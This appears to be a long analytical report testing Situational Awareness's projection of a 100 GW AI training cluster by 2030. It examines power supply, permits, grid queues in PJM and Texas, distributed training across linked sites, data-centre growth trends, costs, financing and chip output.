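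Transformers raise the voltage at the power plant and lower it again at the data centre. A fleet of 103 combined-cycle blocks has about 309 generators, each of which usually needs its own large transformer, and the data centre needs hundreds more. In 2024 Epoch AI put the delivery time for transformers at up to two years. In mid-2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average at about two and a half years.

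Gas plants also need an air permit before construction. A new combined-cycle plant needs a full federal permit if it would emit more than 100 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Even with good controls, a 1.2 GW block emits roughly 200 to 250 tons. The developer has to fit the best available controls and show that the local air will stay within national limits. The permitting agency legally has a year to decide once the application is complete, and preparing the application takes months more. In Memphis, xAI angered many residents by running gas turbines for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

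| Step | Typical wait | Cluster on the grid | Cluster with its own plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection of a load above 200 MW | over 55 months | needed | avoided |
| Connection of a new power plant | about 5 years (2024) | needed | avoided |
| Long-distance transmission line | about 10 years (2024) | probably needed | avoided |
| Large transformers | 2 to 2.5 years | needed | needed |
| Air permit for gas plants | 1 to 1.5 years | needed | needed |
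| Local consent | varies | needed | needed |

Many of these steps can run in parallel. For a cluster on the grid, the connection and the power lines take longest, while for one with its own plants, the wait for turbines does.

### PJM's shortage

PJM runs the country's largest grid, which is already short of capacity. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had secured 149.2 GW for the year starting in June 2028, 6.8 GW less than its reliability requirement. That requirement is the capacity needed to keep shortages to one event in ten years. PJM still has a reserve margin of 14.7%, so blackouts aren't certain, but it will run the grid with more risk than the requirement allows.

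Plants that clear the auction receive $325 per megawatt per day, the most that federal regulators allow. At that price, a 100 GW customer would pay about $12 billion a year for capacity, which it could easily afford. But the auction brought in only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades. The price cap may be part of the reason. Slow grid connections and the wait for turbines also matter, and a higher price would not fix them quickly.

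The cluster would add more than 60% to PJM's forecast peak for summer 2027, which Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* gives as about 160 GW. It would also need more than three times the increase PJM expects in its peak between 2024 and 2030. Sonal Patel's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026) puts that increase at about 32 GW, with data centres responsible for roughly 30 GW.

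PJM planned a special purchase of "backstop" capacity to close the gap, with bidding to start on 30 September. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports that PJM then delayed the purchase. PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026) reports that bidding would open on 1 March 2027 and winners would be announced on 10 May.

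Utilities in PJM's region have since cut their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM might buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The July figure therefore probably overstates the shortage. A smaller shortage helps existing customers more than the cluster, because a grid that just meets its requirement still has no 100 GW to spare. PJM has scheduled its next auction for December 2026, covering the year that starts in June 2029.

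PJM is also changing its connection rules. A new fast track would study and connect up to ten projects a year within 36 months, if each is at least 250 MW, according to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026). Ten combined-cycle blocks a year would add 12 GW, which is useful but well below the 31 GW a year that the cluster's gas fleet needs. Another proposal would make data centres that don't pay for new capacity cut their use when demand is high. A cluster with backup generators could accept that condition fairly easily.

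### The Texas audit

Texas has been the obvious alternative because it has plenty of private land, gas and sunshine and a reputation for fast permits. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and no more projects could advance until it was finished. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says data centres make up about 90% of the 474 GW of new requests. That total is close to the average output of all US power plants, so most of these projects will never be built.

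The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, is checking about 300 projects first. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that a developer has to show control of the site, orders or delivery schedules for specialised equipment, and a financial commitment of $50,000 per megawatt. ERCOT staff will also visit sites that are due to open soon. The commitment for 100 GW would be $5 billion, less than 0.2% of the cost of a $3 trillion cluster. The audit might help a serious buyer if it removes speculative projects from the queue.

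The pause is narrower than the governor's order suggests. State regulators let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, according to Pillsbury. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) notes that the directive leaves out many projects. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* reports that ERCOT would miss an August deadline for sorting the first group of projects but still had to issue study results by 9 April 2027. ERCOT hoped to file its audit reports by 10 December 2026 and said no large data centre would get approval before mid-December.

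The highest demand on the Texas grid through 2025 was about 85 GW, less than the cluster would draw. The grid's size is a bigger obstacle than a delay of a few months, which would not decide whether the cluster is feasible.

### Local opposition

The audit came as data centres were becoming an election issue. In a June 2026 poll reported by Inside Climate News, 56% of Texans and 62% of rural respondents opposed building data centres in their communities. Landowners are also fighting the 765-kilovolt lines that Texas approved partly to serve data centres. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, at the centre of the country's largest data centre hub, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

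On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These were places where opponents had organised well enough to get a vote, so the results overstate how hard it would be to find a willing community. Some rural counties would welcome the tax revenue. But transmission lines and pipelines cross many counties, and one unwilling county can delay the whole route.

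### The essay's remedy

Situational Awareness proposes removing most of these obstacles through federal action. Aschenbrenner wants exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. He also wants the federal government to permit transmission lines, override utility regulation, and use its powers to open up land and routes. He writes that with these changes the United States can build like no other country, "at least in red states".

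Part of this has happened. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review must cover. A tax law passed that July let developers pay for faster reviews, with the longest kind limited to one year. The same month, the president ordered agencies to use exemptions for large data centre projects and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy also chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants that month. The House of Representatives passed a broader permitting bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, but it still needed Senate approval.

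NEPA matters less to the cluster than Aschenbrenner suggests. It applies when a project needs federal land, money or certain federal permits. A gas plant and data centre on private land in Texas or Pennsylvania may need no NEPA review, though they still need air permits under a different law. Exemptions would help most with interstate pipelines, transmission lines across federal land, and solar farms in states such as Nevada.

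Federal powers could change most in transmission, where states also have the most to lose. States approve most new lines, and FERC can overrule a state only inside corridors that the Department of Energy has designated. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. State regulators objected that the law leaves this job to them. They also worry that if a data centre closes early, the utility that built lines for it may have to recover the cost from other customers.

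Objectors also argue that reviews and local hearings give residents their main chance to challenge pollution, noise and water use. Overriding these reviews and hearings could increase the opposition that voters showed in November. Abbott's order counts against Aschenbrenner's confidence in red states, because Texas, the largest of them, slowed connections in response to voters. Faster permits might still save a large project several years, but they would not produce more turbines, so on their own they could not get the cluster running by 2030.

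### What on-site power gives up

A cluster with its own gas plants needs no grid-connection study or long-distance power lines, but its builder still needs a gas pipeline, transformers and an air permit. When Epoch AI looked at off-grid power, it knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of it. Since then, plans for GW Ranch in Texas have exceeded that figure.

Without a grid connection, the cluster would mainly lose access to shared reserve. Going by GW Ranch's ratio, it would need about 150 GW of plants instead of 124 GW. The additional 26 GW would cost $43 billion to $55 billion at recent prices.

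The chips lose about that much value in a month, so going off-grid would pay for itself if it let the cluster open a month sooner. But the extra plants would raise the gas turbine capacity needed from 83 to about 100 GW, and turbines are in shorter supply than grid connections.

An isolated cluster also has nowhere to sell spare electricity when its chips are idle, and its power plants have to follow every change in its load. Training can make that load swing sharply, because all the chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Batteries can absorb the swings, but they add to the cost.

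Many developers use on-site plants as a stopgap. Crusoe plans to move its Abilene data centre fully onto the grid eventually, and xAI's Colossus uses grid power off-peak and its own generators at peak times. This suits both sides fairly well, because the data centre can open early and the grid doesn't need new capacity to meet peak demand. The owner still needs nearly a full set of generators, even if they run for only a few hours a year.

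### How to train one model in many places

Whether the cluster could use the 100 locations in Aschenbrenner's footnote instead of one depends on how often the sites have to exchange data.

Training a model takes many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measured in tokens (pieces of words), and calculate how to adjust each of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its answers. These adjustments are called the gradient. With data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy before starting the next batch.

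The exchange takes time for two reasons. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so distance causes a delay that no equipment can remove. The gradient is also huge, and it takes longer to send over a connection with less bandwidth (data carried per second). More fibres and switches can increase bandwidth.

Companies already split training between data centres on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is building a network to train models across several regions.

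### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI worked out a possible design for a much larger network, with data centres beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would link the sites, which together would draw 10 GW and run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips.

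The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI's limit is that the exchange between sites should add no more than 5% to each step, or about a quarter of a second. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending 16 bits for each parameter at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes about another 190 milliseconds, so the total is just within the limit.

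Six petabits per second is thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centre buildings and $150 billion for the computing racks. At worst, transferring the data would add five days to a 100-day run, and developers could avoid part of that delay by sending some results while the chips compute others.

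Batch size is the least certain input. If a batch is too large, the extra tokens improve the model very little. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller training runs, while the largest batch DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and a quarter-second exchange could lengthen training by about 80%. The design therefore needs either very large batches or a way to exchange data less often.

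Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a method called DiLoCo, in which each site makes many updates to its own copy of the model before the sites merge their copies. It worked well on small models, but it may produce somewhat worse models at the largest scale. Developers also use a growing share of their computing for tasks that distant sites can do almost independently, such as having a model attempt millions of practice problems and then learn from the results.

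### Scaling the design to 100 GW

The same method gives a rough picture of a 100 GW network made up of 100 sites of 1 GW each on an 11,000 km ring. Suppose that the network does ten times as much computing in the same 100 days, that developers increase the model and the training data equally, and that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the data, as Epoch AI assumes.

| | Epoch AI's design | Scaled to 100 GW |
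|---|---|---|
| Sites | 23 | 100 |
| Length of the ring | 4,800 km | 11,000 km |
| Parameters | 72 trillion | 228 trillion |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens | 6,300 trillion tokens |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| Time per step | 4.8 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Delay from distance and switches | 24 milliseconds | 58 milliseconds |
| Bandwidth for a 5% slowdown | 6 petabits per second | 48 petabits per second |
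| Cost of the network | $410 million | about $5 billion |

The network would remain a tiny part of the cost, but achieving enough bandwidth is harder. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that links between data centres could reach 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030. Exchanging data between sites would slow training by up to 9% at 20 petabits per second and by up to 36% at 4. Chips that did twice as much computing per watt would allow a larger model and raise the 9% to about 14%. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the cluster never computes and communicates at the same time, so limited bandwidth would probably slow training but not prevent it.

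The electricity supply is harder to scale. The sites in Epoch AI's design have an average of about 435 MW to spare, so a 100 GW cluster would need about 230 of them. Epoch AI admits that the plants it chose are unlikely to have that much available. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of its potential annual output, but PJM, which operates the grid there, needs such plants on the hottest days. The data centres would have to shut down or use backup power at those times. Such flexibility might free up 76 GW nationwide, which is still less than the cluster needs.

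Splitting the cluster solves some problems better than others. A 1 GW site needs no 765-kilovolt corridors of its own, and its air pollution is much easier to keep within limits. Splitting also reduces the danger to the grid from a sudden disconnection. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a power line fault, and 1.5 GW of demand disappeared within seconds. If a single 100 GW site disconnected in the same way, it could bring down a regional grid.

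Splitting the cluster into a hundred 1 GW sites would still leave each site in the slow queue for loads above 200 MW, and staying below that size would take more than 500 sites. The builder would also have to deal with a hundred local governments and their residents. However, one refusal would remove only 1% of the cluster, which is a large advantage over a single site. The number of turbines would hardly change, because the grid can't supply the firm capacity at any location.

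A builder would probably do best with something in between, such as 20 campuses of 5 GW, many with their own power plants beside gas fields. Epoch AI expects a similar pattern. It thinks companies prefer large campuses, because they are simpler to run and suit any future training method, but will split clusters above about 10 GW across sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

### How much power one company could gather

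Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, and a distributed network 2 to 45 GW. The network estimate starts from about 40 GW of capacity at all US data centres, projected to grow by 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumes that the leading company has a third of this AI capacity and can devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives a central estimate of 8 GW. The range is wide because the growth rates and current capacity are uncertain.

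Forecasts of US AI capacity in 2030 have since risen to 50 to 100 GW, and the same 26% share of that would be 13 to 26 GW. For that share to reach 100 GW, the country would need about 380 GW of AI data centres. Otherwise, one company or government project would have to use all the capacity in the highest forecast.

The range of 2 to 45 GW assumes that power supply grows only as fast as utilities and analysts expected, so it is not a physical limit. Epoch AI wrote that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get considerably more by planning three to five years ahead. A company starting in 2024 had time to do this before 2030. Turbine queues now run into the 2030s, so a company starting today could exceed the forecasts by much less.

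### Whether linked sites are one cluster

Linked sites count as one training cluster if they can train a single model together without a large loss of speed. The distance between them doesn't matter, and Aschenbrenner's footnote suggests that he would accept 100 locations. A network like Epoch AI's would qualify. Data centres with the same owner would not qualify if the links between them were too slow or most of them were busy serving customers.

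A single cluster is becoming harder to distinguish from the rest of a company's computers as more training consists of work that needs little communication. A company could use almost any of its data centres to generate practice attempts for a new model, so most of its computers might come to count as its largest cluster. Counting them this way would make 100 GW easier to reach, but the projection would then be closer to a forecast of one company's total computing than of one machine.

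Splitting the cluster would also weaken the security that Aschenbrenner wants. He argues for building in the United States partly because physical access makes a model easier to steal. With data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so the owner of 100 sites would have to guard each one as carefully as a single-site cluster.

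## Are the largest clusters growing towards 100 gigawatts?

The largest AI data centres roughly match Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026, but the biggest site now under construction is less than a quarter of the size he projected for 2028. The record for a single site is about 1 GW. If it keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 33 GW at the end of 2030 and 100 GW in 2032. At the slower pace of known projects, it will reach only about 8 GW at the end of 2030. Computing capacity is growing faster than power, so a cluster with the 100 million H100-equivalents he projected could still arrive around 2030, but it would probably need only 20 to 25 GW.

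### The essay's table and the real record

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The table compares these figures with those in *Situational Awareness*. The 2028 figures are for sites under construction.

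| Year | Power in the essay | Largest site by IT power | H100-equivalents in the essay | Largest site by computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 GW | 0.24 GW (Google, Papillion) | 100,000 | 100,000 (Colossus 1) |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 1.04 GW (New Carlisle) | 1 million | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 2.26 GW (Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin) | 10 million | 5.1 million (OpenAI, New Mexico) |

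The essay's forecast for 2026 is good, especially for computing, which grew elevenfold in under two years. The power figure is right partly because two errors cancelled out. The largest site in 2024 already had more than twice the power listed in the essay's table, but the power of the largest site then grew 4.4-fold in 26 months, compared with the essay's forecast of tenfold in 24 months.

The essay's 10 GW figure for 2028 is over four times the capacity of Fairwater Wisconsin, which Microsoft should finish in the second quarter of that year. Including cooling, at the usual ratio for a large technology company, would raise Fairwater's capacity to about 2.7 GW, and the essay's figure would still be about 3.7 times as large.

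A large data centre is not necessarily one training cluster. SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and an owner can divide a site among many jobs. The largest cluster that has trained a model may therefore be smaller than the largest site. It could also be larger if a company has linked several campuses.

### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Few owners publish the power capacity of their sites, so Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. For one Google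 building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the power each chip's server needs. This method is more reliable, but owners seldom disclose the number. To estimate when a building starts operating, Epoch AI normally adds 150 days to the date its roof is finished, to allow time to fit out the interior and install the racks.

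The cooling method depends on identifying the equipment correctly. The researchers once mistook Fairwater Wisconsin's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and a starting date to be within six months. New Carlisle could therefore plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW. An error of the same size would put Fairwater at no more than 3.2 GW, less than a third of the essay's 10 GW.

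Missing sites are a bigger problem for the later years. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed, so its list rarely extends more than two or three years ahead. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in February 2025 to 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, so companies that break ground in 2027 or 2028 could still open very large sites by the end of 2030, and none of those sites are on the list yet.

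### Extrapolating the power record

Epoch AI counts six new power records between August 2024 and June 2026. A line through them gives growth of 2.3-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW in the autumn of 2026, about 50 months before the end of 2030. Five more doublings fit into that time:

1.037 GW × 2⁵ = 33 GW.

Other growth rates give very different results:

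| Assumption | Growth per year | Largest site at the end of 2030 | Reaches 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 33 GW | 2032 |
| Low end of the trend's 90% range | 1.9× | 15 GW | late 2033 |
| High end of the trend's 90% range | 2.7× | 65 GW | mid-2031 |
| Pace from New Carlisle now to Fairwater in 2028 | 1.6× | 8 GW | about 2036 |
| Pace needed for the essay's figure | 3.0× | 100 GW | end of 2030 |

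To reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, the record would have to double every 7.6 months, which is faster than the high end of the range. Epoch AI also randomly shifted its power estimates and dates 10,000 times to test how much errors in them could change the trend. Most of these trials gave growth rates between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and even 2.9-fold growth would leave the record slightly below 100 GW.

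Six records are a small sample, and two of them were set by expansions of New Carlisle when it already held the record. The planned sites suggest a slowdown. The next expansion of Colossus 2, to 1,531 MW in early 2027, roughly keeps up with the trend, but the three record-breaking sites due in 2028 have only about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the planned sites and found growth of 1.5-fold a year, a little slower than the pace in the table. At that rate the record would be about 6 GW at the end of 2030.

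Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five uncertain construction schedules. For 2028, the list is probably missing few larger sites, since a site of several gigawatts would already be a conspicuous building project. The planned sites are much weaker evidence for 2030, and 8 GW is better read as the outcome if nobody starts anything unusually large in the next two years.

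### Announced sites above 5 GW

In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing at a former uranium processing plant. At least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure will support the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The first 800 MW of computing should open in 2028, and construction should run through 2032. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala) relays a description of it as the largest such project announced.

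If the campus grew steadily from 800 MW at the end of 2028 to 10 GW at the end of 2032, it would have about 5 GW at the end of 2030. Its IT power would be lower if the 10 GW also covers cooling. Even on schedule, the campus would reach 10 GW, the essay's figure for 2028, four years late, and the 100 GW cluster would need ten such campuses.

The financing is unusually firm for a project at this stage. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Nvidia would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss if OpenAI gives up the lease, no other tenant appears, and SB Energy has to sell the site. The local agreements are less advanced. In a November 2026 term sheet, Pike County (2026) describes up to 17 data centre buildings and asks for public comments before it reaches a definitive agreement with SB Energy. The proposed payments to local governments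 and schools depend on how many buildings the company completes.

The Stratos project in Utah could eventually use 9 GW, more electricity than the rest of the state uses. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of construction, and that the project's backers plan to begin with 1.5 GW. The Information also found that power capacity for the most ambitious AI data centres is coming online much more slowly than it is being announced.

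Judging by these projects, 8 GW seems a little low for 2030 and 33 GW seems high. A single 33 GW campus would be more than three times the size of the largest one announced, and its builder would have to start within about two years. A company could reach 33 GW sooner by linking several campuses, but they would still need the same total generating capacity.

### Computing is growing faster than power

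Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the computing record has grown faster than the power record. Epoch AI found that the computing record has risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 100 million in spring 2030. With simulated errors in the data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which puts the date between 2029 and late 2031.

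The power needed per H100-equivalent is already falling. The table shows each site's IT power divided by its computing capacity, based on Epoch AI's current estimates and its projections for 2028, which Kiplinger published in a ranking of the largest sites of 2030.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, now | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 1.27 |
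| Colossus 2, now | 946 MW | 1.11 million | 0.85 |
| Abilene, now | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | 0.50 |
| Meta Hyperion, 2028 | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million | 0.40 |
| OpenAI New Mexico, 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | 0.34 |

New Carlisle needs more power than the others because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's recent ones. The improvement in computing per watt is clearest when an old site expands. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that increasing that site's IT power by 67%, from 237 to 395 MW, will raise its computing capacity 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028.

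Aschenbrenner's 1 kW per H100-equivalent is therefore about right for 2026 and much too high for 2030. If computing keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, computing per watt improves by about 43% a year. Colossus 2's 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent would fall to about 0.22 kW by spring 2030, and 100 million H100-equivalents would need 22 GW of IT power. If efficiency improved by only 34% a year, the rate *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for leading systems between 2019 and 2025, they would need about 28 GW. An estimate of 20 to 25 GW seems reasonable, or 24 to 35 GW with cooling.

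The computing trend may slow too. If it continued, the largest site would have nine or ten million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, about twice as many as OpenAI's New Mexico site is expected to have. Computing power grows only about 2.1-fold a year from Colossus 2 to the New Mexico site. At that rate, the largest site would have roughly 35 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030.

An H100-equivalent is also a crude measure, since it counts the 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ. The difference may be large for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that early samples running one model produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. That test measured inference, and the gain in training could be smaller.

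### Would builders use 100 GW anyway?

Aschenbrenner replies that developers would use the same power and get more computing. 100 GW would run about 450 million H100-equivalents at 0.22 kW each.

He is probably right that developers would use at least some of the savings for more computing. They have been buying more efficient chips for years, and the power of their largest sites has still grown 2.3-fold annually. But that trend already reflects how much of each efficiency gain they chose to use for more computing. The reply is a reason to think the largest site might grow past 25 GW, but not that it will grow faster than the trend, which leads to 33 GW.

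Besides money, developers need land, turbines and a willing community to power a single site, and these are harder to get for 100 GW than for 25 GW. A company that could match its rivals with 25 GW of better chips would have good reason to open that cluster first.

### Published forecasts for 2030

The main published forecasts are well below 100 GW:

| Forecast | What it covers | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
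| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | largest training run | 4–16 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | leading AI supercomputer on one campus | 9 GW |
| IFP | largest clusters, possibly at several sites | about 5 GW |

EPRI and Epoch AI start from the computation used in the largest training runs, which grows four- to fivefold a year. They divide this by the annual improvement in energy efficiency and by the growth in how long a run lasts, because a longer run can do the same work with fewer chips. With typical values from their analysis, the sum is:

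4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8-fold growth in power a year.

Their full range is 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. The low end continues the past trend in the power of training clusters. Many training runs already last more than 100 days, so the high end assumes that developers will lengthen them by only 10% to 20% a year, more slowly than before, and buy more chips to compensate. The forecast treats 4 and 16 GW as the 10th and 90th percentiles. It doesn't model whether anyone could supply the power, and its authors doubt that the upper end is feasible by 2030.

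*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates from the power needs of 57 systems, each among the world's ten most powerful when it opened between 2019 and early 2025. Their power needs roughly doubled every year. If that growth continues from Colossus, which needed 300 MW in March 2025, the largest system will need 9 GW in June 2030. It would have two million chips and a hundred times the computing capacity of Colossus, or about 20 million H100-equivalents. The forecast has held up well so far, since it implies about 0.9 GW for November 2026, slightly less than New Carlisle has.

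The forecasts for training runs are naturally lower than those for sites, because a company rarely uses a whole site for one run. But a 33 GW site would be more than twice the top of the forecast range for training runs, so either those forecasts are too low or the recent growth in power won't last. The sites planned for 2028 suggest that the growth won't last.

### What 100 GW of data centres would cost

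Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and utility works. Measured by facility power, the cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt, so a 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion. Other estimates are higher:

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
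| Epoch AI, facility power | $30 billion | $3.0 trillion |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | $3.5 trillion |
| Epoch AI, IT power | $38 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| Foxconn, with Vera Rubin chips | up to $47 billion | $4.7 trillion |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | $5–6 trillion |

The Bernstein and Nvidia figures come from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's analysts thought Nvidia's figure reflected more expensive future chips. A newer figure from Foxconn, which builds Nvidia's servers, supports that reading. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a price of about $9.1 million for each of 3,557 server racks, or $32 billion before buildings and power equipment. Both Foxconn and Nvidia profit when customers plan for high prices, but $3 trillion now looks like the low end.

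Aschenbrenner's estimate of $1 trillion for a 100-gigawatt cluster works out to only $10 billion per gigawatt in 2030, because he assumed that computing would get cheaper but not more energy-efficient. In practice, new chips do more computing per watt as well as per dollar, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time.

His figures fit together much better without the power column. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 to 25 GW of IT power would cost $760 billion to $950 billion. A trillion-dollar cluster with 100 million H100-equivalents is therefore a fairly consistent forecast for around 2030, but it would need only about a quarter of the electricity he forecast.

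### Who could pay for it?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that combined rate of about $740 billion a year, a $3 trillion cluster would take all four companies' capital spending for about four years, or Amazon's alone for almost 14.

Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, expected the 14 largest publicly owned data centre operators to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little less than $450 billion in 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If spending kept growing at the 2026 rate, the companies would have to borrow a great deal. If the four companies'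 spending grew by 20% a year instead, they would spend about $4.8 trillion from 2027 through 2030, and the cluster would take more than 60% of it.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading AI companies getting more computing power. Situational Awareness cites historical precedents for investment on this scale. British railway companies invested about 40% of a year's GDP over the 1840s, or roughly 4% a year. Spending $3 trillion over four years would be a little over 2% of US GDP annually. The country could afford that, but the cluster would be a single project, unlike the many separate railway ventures, and its chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

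Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its life. The estimate is $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. At those rates, a 100 GW cluster would cost $700 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. Aschenbrenner imagined a company like Google reaching $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about 2026. The cluster's owner would need at least seven times that to cover its costs, unless investors or a government paid for the cluster in the hope of much larger gains later.

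### Are there enough chips?

Chip output has grown faster than many people expected. AI chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia accounting for 65.5%, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Making 100 million at that rate would take more than five years, but the world's total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. If that continues, the total would grow from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to more than 100 million around the middle of 2027. Epoch AI's earlier median estimate was that manufacturers would produce 100 million by 2030, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

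Aschenbrenner's essay reaches a similar conclusion from factory capacity. He estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can process about 400,000 advanced wafers a month, each with room for roughly 35 H100s. A full year's output would be 168 million H100s, more than the cluster needs. He expects high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor to be the tighter limits, and Asterisk names the same two.

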